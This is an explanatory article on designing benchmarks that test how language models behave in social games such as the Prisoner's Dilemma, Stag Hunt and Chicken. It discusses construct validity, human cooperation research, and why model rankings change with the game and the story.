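# Designing benchmarks for AI social behaviour: why one scenario is not enough

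## Games as tests of how an AI treats others

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare different AI systems or versions of one system. Most benchmarks measure knowledge or skill, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing faulty computer code. A smaller group measures social decision-making, which means choosing an action whose result depends on or affects other people or agents. A program makes such decisions when it negotiates a price for its owner or divides scarce computing time among several users.

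Researchers usually test how an AI treats others by having it play a game in the economist's sense. Such a game is only an incentive structure, made up of the players, the actions open to each of them, and the payoffs for every combination of actions. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text.

### How a language model plays

The experimenter first writes the game as a prompt, the text the model replies to. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models using prompts with three parts. The rules state the number of rounds and describe the payoffs in words, the history lists what both players did and earned in each earlier round, and the query asks for the next choice. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, because a model that saw the words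 "cooperate" and "defect" might react to their moral connotations and ignore the payoffs. Models can also favour whichever option comes first, so Affonso drew the labels at random for each match and shuffled their order.

A short program then searches the reply for one of the labels and records the matching action. Experimenters differ over how much text they allow. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, cut off OpenAI's models after 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) and Meta's LLaMa-2 after 8, whereas Affonso allowed 4,096 or more, enough for a model to reason at length before choosing. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,535 high-stakes stories built on two-player games, marks replies with no readable choice as wrong, so a model that declines to play scores no better than one that makes the harmful choice.

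A single reply is weak evidence of how a language model behaves, because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at ordinary settings the same prompt can lead to cooperation on one run and defection on the next. Lorè and Heydari therefore ran every prompt 300 times on each model. Researchers usually summarise the results as a cooperation rate, the share of rounds or runs in which the model cooperated. A model that cooperates in seven rounds of ten has a rate of 0.7, whether it defects in the last three rounds or at scattered points in the match.

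### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best known of these games is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players decide, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 there are four possible results (the player's own payoff comes first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

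If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so a player who cares only about their own points can choose it without guessing what the partner will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if both reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

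Lorè and Heydari use the usual letters for the payoffs: T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating with a defector. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever the exact numbers.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0, while in each of the other three outcomes at least one player would gain by switching to defection. Total welfare is the sum of all the players' payoffs, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and in this game the only equilibrium has the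 lowest total welfare.

Mutual cooperation does not have the highest total payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Affonso's "harsh" version raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 7 and keeps the others the same. One player exploiting the other then yields 7 points in total, against 6 for mutual cooperation, so a player who wanted the largest total would have no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. Total welfare also doesn't reflect how the payoffs are divided. Cobben and colleagues use it as their main measure, but they checked it against two alternatives, the payoff of the worse-off player and a product of both players' gains, and found that the best outcome was the same under all three in 90 per cent of their scenarios.

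Repeating the game gives self-interested players no reason to cooperate if both know when it will end. In the last round, neither has future cooperation to protect, so each does better by defecting. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Self-interested players can sustain cooperation, by rewarding it and punishing defection, only when the end is unknown or never comes. In many tests of language models, the players are told the number of rounds, so a purely self-interested expert would defect throughout.

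### Five other standard games

In the **Stag Hunt**, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In Affonso's version, each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they split, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and nobody gains by betraying a partner who hunts stag. The social problem is therefore assurance, since stag is the better bet only for a player who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to hunt it too.

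**Chicken** is named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the table above produces this game, so that yielding to a defector gives 1 and mutual defection, the crash, gives 0. There are then two equilibria in which one player yields and the other does not, and the problem is brinkmanship, or who gives way. With these payoffs, a capitulation (5 and 1) has the same total welfare as a fair settlement (3 and 3). Cobben and colleagues often found this tie in their own Chicken scenarios.

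The **Battle of the Sexes** is called Bach or Stravinsky in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). Two players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. In Affonso's version, agreeing on one option gives them 10 and 7, agreeing on the other gives them 7 and 10, and failing to agree gives them nothing. The game isolates the problem of reaching agreement when preferences differ, and people who play it repeatedly tend to take turns.

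The **public goods game** extends the conflict of the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. For example, four players each hold 10 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot, and every token in the pot gives each player half a token. Each contributed token therefore returns two tokens to the group but only half a token to the contributor. A self-interested player free-rides by contributing nothing, although everyone would gain if all contributed everything.

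In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers to split a sum, such as 100 tokens, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer one token. The game tests fairness and the willingness to give up tokens to punish unfairness. The experimenter records the size of offers and the rate of rejection, because the game has no cooperative action to count. Total welfare is also of little use as a measure, because every accepted split adds up to 100.

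### Games, stories and scenarios

The payoff table above shows a Prisoner's Dilemma without any context. Two hospitals in one district could face the same dilemma during a shortage of blood plasma. Each must decide by Monday, without knowing what the other will do, whether to put its spare stock into a common reserve or hold it back. If both share, each can keep three operating theatres open. If both hold back, each can keep one open. If only one shares, the hospital that held back draws on both stocks and runs five theatres, while the hospital that shared runs none.

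The hospital version is exactly the game in the table with a story added, meaning text that presents the game as a situation. Cobben and colleagues build their test items this way. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or press ahead with the weapons, while a rival state makes the same choice. A story is seldom neutral, however. Readers of the hospital version know that there are patients in the other building, whom the table represents only as the partner's points. Models respond to the difference. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left the payoffs, models played the equilibrium in about 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

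A scenario is one complete test situation, made up of a game, a story, the partners, and the rules on talking and repetition. Lorè and Heydari use the word in nearly this sense. They combined each of four games with each of five stories, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends, to make 20 scenarios. They put the story in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and the payoffs in the user's message.

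The focal agent is the AI system under test, here the model that decides for one of the hospitals. Its partners are the other players, who may be scripted programs, other models, copies of the focal agent, or people. The experimenter creates a new scenario by replacing a partner hospital that always shares with one that held back last month, even if the game and story stay the same. Letting the two hospitals exchange a message before they choose also creates a new scenario.

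A suite is a set of scenarios that a designer chooses and scores together to support one claim. Context-dependence is any change in the focal agent's behaviour when the scenario changes, whether or not the change is warranted. A model shows context-dependence if it shares with a generous hospital but refuses to share with one that hoards, or if it shares only when "share" is the first option listed. Since a change in behaviour can reflect good judgement, as in the first case, or error, as in the second, a designer has to find out which one explains it.

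### From the economics laboratory to language models

Economists ran these games with human players long before language models existed. Traditional game theory assumes that players are rational and selfish. Experiments showed that people depart from both assumptions, and the study of these departures became known as behavioural game theory. Affonso cites meta-analyses that put average cooperation in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas at about 37 per cent, although the equilibrium is zero, and the average ultimatum offer at 40 per cent of the sum. AI researchers therefore inherited tests with a well-developed theory and human results for comparison.

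The first trials on language models were small and used single rounds. John Horton tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other cannot reject the split, and Gati Aher and colleagues used the ultimatum game. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) used ten-round matches and a much wider range of incentives, covering 144 different two-player, two-action games. They described the payoffs in plain text, called the options F and J, and asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for single-token answers at temperature zero. Affonso's three-block prompts and neutral letters come directly from this design.

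Akata and colleagues then studied two games more closely, adding scripted partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, after a partner defected in the first round, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner that alternated between the two options, even though it could predict the alternation when asked. GPT-4 behaved the same way when the experimenters changed the order of the options, the labels, and the unit of payment from points to dollars or coins. They concluded that GPT-4 was "particularly unforgiving and selfish" in games of the Prisoner's Dilemma family and described such patterns as "broad cognitive tendencies".

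One further run makes that conclusion look too strong. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three. Its behaviour had stayed the same when earlier checks varied the surface details of the prompt, but one added sentence about the partner changed it. GPT-4 was also told that the match would last ten rounds. Constant defection is the equilibrium of such a match, as Akata and colleagues acknowledge, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma a selfish player would have made the same moves as one that thought its task was to solve the game correctly.

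GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still describe a model's character from its moves. Affonso's cooperation rates run from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Affonso calls the profiles behind such figures "strategic personalities". The paper's opening figure presents the rates as results for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but according to the methods section they pool ten games, including the public goods game and a puzzle about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The two models also met different partners. GPT-5 Nano played other models, itself and scripted programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only scripted programs, each once per game.

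These mismatches cannot explain most of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's cooperation. It would therefore have mostly defected against nearly any mix of partners. The two models did behave very differently in these tests, but Affonso presented the games as abstract rules. Affonso also planned versions with cover stories but did not run them at scale. How either model would treat the other hospital is still unknown.

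Van Duijn and colleagues, who survey studies of mostly older models, conclude that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". In the same chapter they warn that good results on tests made for humans do not establish a general capacity, and that warning applies to their own summary too. Calling a model "cooperative" because it cooperated in one scenario is a prediction about scenarios nobody has run, and it needs evidence that the model would still cooperate if the game, story or partner changed. A health authority relies on this prediction when it reads "cooperative" in a test report and lets the model manage a hospital's plasma, where the partner was not in the test and nobody has written down the payoffs.

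## Deciding what the score should mean

A health authority that reads "cooperative" in a test report may expect the model to share more than other models do in most situations. It may instead expect the model to be good at finding arrangements that leave both hospitals better off, or to share with hospitals that share in return and stop when one hoards. These claims need different evidence, so a designer has to choose between them before writing any scenarios.

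### Tendency, skill and pattern of response

A general tendency is a level of behaviour that persists when circumstances change. For example, a designer might claim that model A cooperates more than model B wherever each side could exploit the other. To support that claim, the designer needs results from several games, stories and partners, and A has to lead in most of them. If A leads in the Prisoner's Dilemma and B leads in the public goods game, averaging the scores will probably rank one above the other, but nobody could use that ranking to predict which would cooperate more in a third game.

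A skill is something a model can do when its instructions call for it, as in "model A can agree on a fair division with a partner who wants something different". To test a skill, the prompt has to state the goal, since a model may otherwise fail to reach an agreement only because it wasn't asked to. The designer also needs an agreed standard of success. Moves alone can be misleading. For example, GPT-4 could predict its partner's choices in the Battle of the Sexes, but its moves didn't show this.

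A pattern of response is the way a model's behaviour depends on its circumstances. For example, a model might share less with a partner that has cheated, but share just as much when the two options swap places. The evidence for a pattern is a set of paired scenarios that differ in one respect. An average is nearly useless for this purpose. Suppose half the partners are generous and half are hoarders. A model that shares with every generous partner and no hoarder has a cooperation rate of 0.5, and so does a model that shares half the time with everybody.

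### Construct validity

We can't measure cooperativeness directly, the way we can measure height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, and they have to infer it from indicators such as moves in a game. Construct validity is the degree to which a score gives evidence about the quantity the test is named after. A precise and repeatable score can still lack construct validity.

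In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim its makers draw from the results. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma test, the phenomenon is cooperativeness, the task is a series of choices between two options, J and F, the metric is the cooperation rate, and the claim is that the model is cooperative.

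Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, so these percentages may not hold for newer benchmarks or for those company tests.

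Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". A model playing a game must also read the payoffs correctly and answer in the required format, and either ability can affect the score. A model that misreads the payoff table may cooperate by mistake, and a low score on *GT-HarmBench* may partly reflect refusals to play. Designers can address this by testing these abilities separately. Before interpreting any moves, they can ask the model to state what each player receives in all four outcomes.

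Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use its results to make claims about "logical reasoning". Similarly, a designer who wants to call an AI "cooperative" based on Prisoner's Dilemma results has to show that other measures give consistent results.

Measurement theorists call such agreement convergent validity. Its counterpart is discriminant validity, which requires a measure to be distinguishable from measures of other things. If cooperation scores rose and fell with arithmetic scores, for instance, the designer might have built another test of arithmetic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* names the latent factor model as the simplest mathematical way to express both ideas. For a set of games it can take this form:

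score in game j = a<sub>j</sub> × tendency + remainder<sub>j</sub>

The number a<sub>j</sub> is how strongly game j depends on the shared tendency, and the remainder contains everything particular to that game, including chance. If all scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between games j and k is a<sub>j</sub> × a<sub>k</sub>. When two games depend equally on the tendency, their correlation is the share of the variation in each game's scores that the tendency explains. A correlation of 0.25 would then mean that the tendency explains a quarter of the variation between players in each game, and the rest comes from the particular game and chance.

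### Evidence for a general tendency in people

Economists and psychologists have estimated such correlations for human players. In 2014 Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand reported a general and lasting inclination to make sacrifices to benefit others, which they called the "cooperative phenotype". *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. The 576 participants played one round each of the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles of the trust game. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to return. Participants also played games in which they could pay to punish someone.

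People who gave more in one of the cooperation games tended to give more in the others. A factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlations, put the cooperation games on one factor and the punishment games on another. So generous people are not necessarily quick to punish selfishness, although theorists often count both as helping the group.

In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) looked for the pattern in more than 7,000 people from Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In Norway, gifts in the dictator game correlated with contributions to a public good at 0.22. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlated with contributions at 0.13 and with gifts at only 0.05, which they could not distinguish from zero. In an American sample, gifts and contributions correlated at 0.31, about the same as in the original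 study.

Reigstad and colleagues take these results as support for a cooperative phenotype. The correlations are nearly all positive but small. By the rule above, a correlation of 0.22 means that about four fifths of the differences between players come from the particular game and from chance. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the favourite game of AI researchers, correlates most weakly with the other games. This may be partly because a single choice between two options is a crude measure, and crude measures correlate poorly with other measures.

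The tendency did last. Reigstad and colleagues grouped the Norwegians by how much they gave in their first games and tested them again about four months later. Those who had given nothing cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent in the later test, compared with roughly 50 per cent for those who had given part of their money and 60 per cent for those who had given all of it. The rates rose in nearly the same steps among the American participants in the original study, starting from 21 per cent for those who had given nothing.

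McAuliffe and colleagues reduced the noise by having 276 people play six rounds in each of three roles. A model with a single factor fitted the decisions badly, but a model with separate factors for the dictator's gifts, the truster's transfers and the trustee's returns fitted well. These three factors correlated at between 0.53 and 0.63. Something general therefore seems to link the games, more strongly than single-round studies suggest, but the games are not interchangeable. McAuliffe and colleagues also point out that the games all involve unearned money and anonymous partners, so part of the shared factor may be a habit for that kind of situation. The shared factor had modest links to what friends and relatives reported about the participants, but most of these links disappeared when 200 of the participants came back for a second session.

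Later studies have mostly found the same mixture. *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* (Mullett, McDonald and Brown, 2019) reports a link that the Norwegian data showed only weakly. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023), Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues gave 176 people ten decisions in the form of everyday stories, such as a shared lottery ticket or two cyclists ahead of the pack. Seven decisions, including those about generosity, trust and free-riding, were mostly positively correlated. Punishment was again not part of this group, and neither was willingness to take a risk on a partner in the Stag Hunt. A designer who averages Stag Hunt and dictator-game results into one cooperation score is therefore combining behaviours that do not reliably go together in people.

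The human correlations don't automatically carry over to language models. Each one describes differences among dozens or thousands of people, while a comparison of models may cover 25 systems from a handful of companies, some of them versions of one another. Whatever makes a person generous in several games may also have no counterpart in a model. The human studies show that "generally cooperative" can be a meaningful description, but a designer who wants to apply it to models has to establish the correlations again among models.

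### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Even consistent people adjust to their partners. In a study by Rostovtseva and colleagues, participants watched a short silent video of the other player, then cooperated more with people whose faces a separate panel had rated generous or trustworthy. Those people were no more cooperative than the others, so the participants were responding to a cue that didn't predict cooperation.

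Some adjustments are justified, however. A hospital manager who shared plasma equally with a reliable neighbour and a proven cheat would be a poor manager. Discovering that a partner cheats is a good reason to act differently, but an irrelevant change, such as a new order of the options, is not.

This distinction leads to a rule for building tests. For every change to a scenario, the designer writes down before running it whether behaviour should change, and in which direction. For the plasma scenario, the list might begin like this:

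| Change | Expected effect on sharing |
|---|---|
| "Hold back" comes before "share" in the list of options | None |
| A table of results replaces the same results in sentences | None |
| The other hospital broke a promise to share last month | Less |
| A hospital that alone holds back can run two theatres, where before it could run five | More |
| The shortage will recur every month, with no known end | More |

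Software testers have used similar pairs for some time. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) borrow two kinds of test from CheckList, a method for testing language software. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, and a directional test changes something that should move the answer a particular way. Greiche and colleagues call success on both "selective robustness".

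Greiche and colleagues' trial run closely resembles the plasma example. The model manages emergency supplies for Hospital A and chooses whether to keep a batch or transfer it to Hospital B. In one version a shared regional arrangement covers both hospitals, and in the other each has its own local arrangement. The researchers expected more transfers under the regional arrangement. They wrote each version in four formats meant to carry the same meaning, then calculated how much changing the format changed the probability of a transfer, on average, and how much higher that probability was in the regional version.

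A designer needs both numbers. A model that always retains the batch is perfectly stable across formats, but the arrangement has no effect on its choice. Terra, one of the two GPT-5.6 models in the trial, failed in the opposite way. The arrangement strongly affected its decision when the prompt connected the two. But in a local version that also stated the manager's responsibilities, its probability of choosing the transfer was 89.9 per cent with one rewording and at most 0.9 per cent with the other three formats.

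A model that never shares plasma cannot share less with a cheat, so it would fail that directional test however it interpreted the broken promise. The designer can add the reverse test, in which a partner that used to hoard begins to share. The expected directions also depend on the agent's purpose. A purely selfish player would hold back in a single round however its partner had behaved before, so the "less" in the table assumes an agent that is willing to share with a partner that deserves it.

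### When people disagree about relevance

People disagree about whether some changes to a scenario should affect a model's behaviour. Suppose a designer presents a Prisoner's Dilemma as a deal between two companies and then as an arrangement between friends, with the same payoffs. People who think the payoffs capture everything at stake will call any difference in cooperation a mistake. Others will say that friends owe each other things that companies do not, and that the payoff table leaves this out. Models do respond to such stories, so the designer has to decide how the score should treat the difference.

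Game theory partly settles whether an agent should cooperate more with a friend than with a business rival. A friend may be a more reliable partner. In the Stag Hunt, this can give a self-interested player a very good reason to cooperate, because cooperating is the best choice when the partner is likely enough to do the same. A designer can therefore predict more cooperation between friends in that game even if the agent is selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, so the same prediction rests on the moral premise that the agent ought to give weight to friendship itself.

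The hospital trial is a hard case of this sort, because the numerical payoffs are identical under both arrangements. Greiche and colleagues justify predicting a change on the grounds that the regional arrangement covers the needs of both hospitals. That is a sensible reason, but someone who assumed the payoffs captured everything relevant would have predicted no change. They also acknowledge that a model can shift in the right direction by the wrong amount. A model that always transfers under the regional arrangement and never under the other passes the directional test, although people might be only moderately more willing to transfer under the regional one. No independent raters checked whether the four formats had the same meaning.

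A designer can narrow many disputes by separating the facts that a story implies. "Friends" usually implies that the two will meet again and that each expects help from the other. Both versions can state these facts outright, and the designer can then vary them one at a time. If only the word "friend" remains in dispute, people outside the project can judge whether it should matter, preferably before anyone sees how the models behaved. Where the judges disagree, reporting how much a model's behaviour shifted is better than marking the shift right or wrong. Whoever deploys the model can then apply a standard that suits its job. A purchasing agent for a public hospital should probably treat a friendly supplier like any other, whereas an assistant that arranges favours among neighbours should take friendship into account.

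### When a single game is enough

A suite of this kind takes work, and one game is enough for many questions. With one game, a researcher can hold everything fixed except the model, knows what a self-interested player would do, and can compare the results with earlier studies that used the same rules. One game can also refute a sweeping claim. If a developer says its model never exploits a cooperative partner, a single well-run Prisoner's Dilemma in which the model does so would disprove that.

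*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) uses one game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, to compare models from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Following an earlier benchmark, each model wrote complete strategies in ordinary language instead of choosing moves directly, with 25 strategies under each of three assigned attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). In the earlier benchmark, each company's own model also turned its strategies into code, so differences in coding skill could be mistaken for differences in strategy. Zúñiga Bolívar avoided this by using one outside model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to convert them all. Generating the full set of 1,800 strategies cost $39.90.

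The strategies then competed in a simulated population of 12 players, four of each attitude. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other players until one attitude had taken over. Over 500 runs with the default prompt, the aggressive attitude won 9 per cent of the time for DeepSeek, 8 per cent for GLM, 2 per cent for Kimi and 1 per cent for Qwen. Chance alone would give 33 per cent. Four of the six differences between pairs of companies were statistically significant. When Zúñiga Bolívar converted a tenth of the strategies again with a different model, each of the four figures changed by at most 4 percentage points and their order stayed the same.

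These results are good evidence for the narrow claim that, under identical rules, the four models' sets of strategies differ in how often aggression takes over. Treating "Chinese models" as one group would hide that difference. But all 500 runs draw on the same 25 strategies per attitude, so the significance tests cannot measure how much a new set from the same model would differ.

Zúñiga Bolívar goes further and concludes that cooperative disposition "is set" at the level of the company. The design cannot support that, because the models wrote aggressive strategies on instruction. Qwen's aggressive strategies were the most ruthless of the four, so its figure of 1 per cent is not a sign of gentleness. Those strategies never cooperated, the other strategies punished them for it, and they earned less than half as much as Qwen's cooperative ones. The order of the companies also depended on how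 the prompt was worded. When it disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, aggression won 18 per cent of the runs for Kimi and 13 per cent for DeepSeek, which now had the lowest figure of the four.

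## Testing whether the result changes with the game and the story

In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, the ranking of the four companies changed when the same game was presented with a different story. To claim that one model is more cooperative than another, a researcher has to show that the ranking holds across different stories and different games. Researchers have now tested both kinds of change, and the results mostly count against rankings based on one scenario.

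### Changing the game

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben and colleagues ran the same 15 models through six games. The scenarios come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read the 1,612 usable entries and picked out 604 in which several parties' choices affect one another. It matched each entry with every game that seemed to fit, about three on average, and wrote a separate story for each match. Each story has two versions of about 310 words, one from each player's point of view, and describes the outcomes without terms such as "payoff". GPT-5.1 then graded all 1,816 stories for realism and for fit with the intended game, and Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

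Two of the six games are new here. In Coordination, the players gain by choosing the same option, whichever it is. In No Conflict, one option is better for both players whatever the other does, so the game is mainly a check on whether a model has understood the situation.

A program confirmed that the recorded payoffs fit the intended game in all but five scenarios. Two members of the research team read 30 stories without seeing the payoffs and named the game in each. They gave the same answer for 26, which suggests that readers can recognise the games, although people outside the team would have provided a better test. GPT-5.1 wrote and graded the scenarios and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its average score of 0.64 is close to the overall average of 0.61, so writing and grading the scenarios does not seem to have helped it much.

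Each model plays both sides. It reads one player's version and chooses, then reads the other player's version separately and chooses again. It succeeds only if the two choices together produce the highest total welfare. The table gives the share of successes for eight of the models and the average for all 15. Every model scored at least 0.96 in No Conflict.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination |
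|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
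| Average of all 15 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, eleventh of the 15 models, and 0.85 in the Stag Hunt, where it tied for first. These scores count only scenarios where it cooperated on both sides, so they understate how often it cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperated on both sides in 18 per cent of the scenarios, defected on both in 53 per cent, and cooperated on only one in nearly all the rest. Counting each choice separately, it cooperated about a third of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about nine times in ten in the Stag Hunt. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, because when Cobben and colleagues ran 50 scenarios from each game five times, the standard deviation of Flash's score was 2 points in one game and 3 in the other.

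Cobben and colleagues do not report how well the rankings in different games agree, so the correlations here were calculated for this reference from their published scores. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt rankings correlate at 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. With only 15 models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.8. Much of the disagreement comes from Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. Without them the correlation rises to 0.87, but leaving out the worst-fitting models always raises a correlation, and a designer couldn't have known beforehand which models those would be. The correlation is 0.46 between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and only 0.10 between Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

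Scores in such a table differ partly because some models score higher in every game and partly because some games are harder for every model. The model-by-game interaction is the part of the variation that arises because models rank differently in different games. GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 3 Flash by 41 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and loses to it by 54 in the Stag Hunt. An average over the two games would put Flash slightly ahead, which is far from the result in either game.

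A defender of the Prisoner's Dilemma can reply that the Stag Hunt measures something else, namely trust under risk, since even a selfish player has reason to hunt stag with a partner it trusts. Flash could then be consistent across both games, looking after its own payoff and expecting others to act sensibly. This fits with Rostovtseva and colleagues' finding that people's Stag Hunt choices were not associated with generosity.

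That is a reasonable account of Gemini 3 Flash, but it works less well for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini, which did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma risks the worst payoff, as hunting stag does, and also gives up the chance of a higher payoff from defecting. A model that accepts both the risk and the lost chance in one game has little reason to refuse the risk alone in the other. Perhaps these models chose the cautious option in the Stag Hunt because it sounds more responsible in a story about dangerous technology, but we can't tell from the scores.

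Even if the reply is right, it limits what we can conclude from a Prisoner's Dilemma score. The score may predict how a model behaves when it could exploit a partner, but a health authority would need other evidence before expecting the same model to join a plasma scheme that works only if everybody joins.

One weakness of this comparison is that GPT-5.1 wrote a new story for each combination of risk and game, so the stories change along with the payoffs. But Cobben and colleagues also ran the scenarios without the story, leaving only a payoff table and two options called Action A and Action B. Flash then reached mutual cooperation in almost none of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and in about 88 per cent of the Stag Hunts. For this model, changing the game makes a large difference even without a story.

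### Keeping the game and changing the story

A few words can change how people play a game. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which they called the "Wall Street Game" for half the players and the "Community Game" for the other half. The payoffs were the same. In the first round, about a third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two thirds of the Community players. Dormitory advisers had nominated the students as especially likely to cooperate or to defect, but these nominations predicted almost nothing about how the students played.

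The students may have been acting rationally. Both players heard the same name, so each had some reason to expect more cooperation in the Community Game, and in a repeated game that expectation can make cooperation worthwhile. The result of the nominations is more worrying for a benchmark designer, because descriptions of the players' characters by people who knew them predicted the first move less well than the name of the game did.

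In 2023, Lorè and Heydari tested three language models on their grid of four games and five stories. GPT-3.5's choices depended mostly on the story and little on the game. The choices of GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 depended on both, with the game mattering more for GPT-4. All three models are now obsolete, but the grid is still a good design because it shows whether a story has the same effect in every game.

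When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, the rate of equilibrium play was 91 per cent, but the models' scores changed by very different amounts. Claude 4.5 Opus dropped from the highest score, 0.98, to zero and defected on both sides in practically every game. At least ten other models also dropped to about zero, while GPT-4o kept a score of 0.29 and Llama 3.3 70B kept 0.08. The bare Prisoner's Dilemma therefore cannot distinguish between most of these models, although their scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 with the stories included.

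In the Stag Hunt, removing the story raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 0.70 to 0.90, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.84 to 0.22. In Chicken, most models scored nearly the same with and without a story. A designer who tested only Chicken would have concluded that stories hardly matter.

Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, played the equilibrium in every bare Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also picked the option that was worse for both players in every bare No Conflict game and matched its own choice in every Coordination game. The most likely explanation is that it always chose the same label. Without the No Conflict games, a researcher might have concluded from the Prisoner's Dilemma results that it was a rational player.

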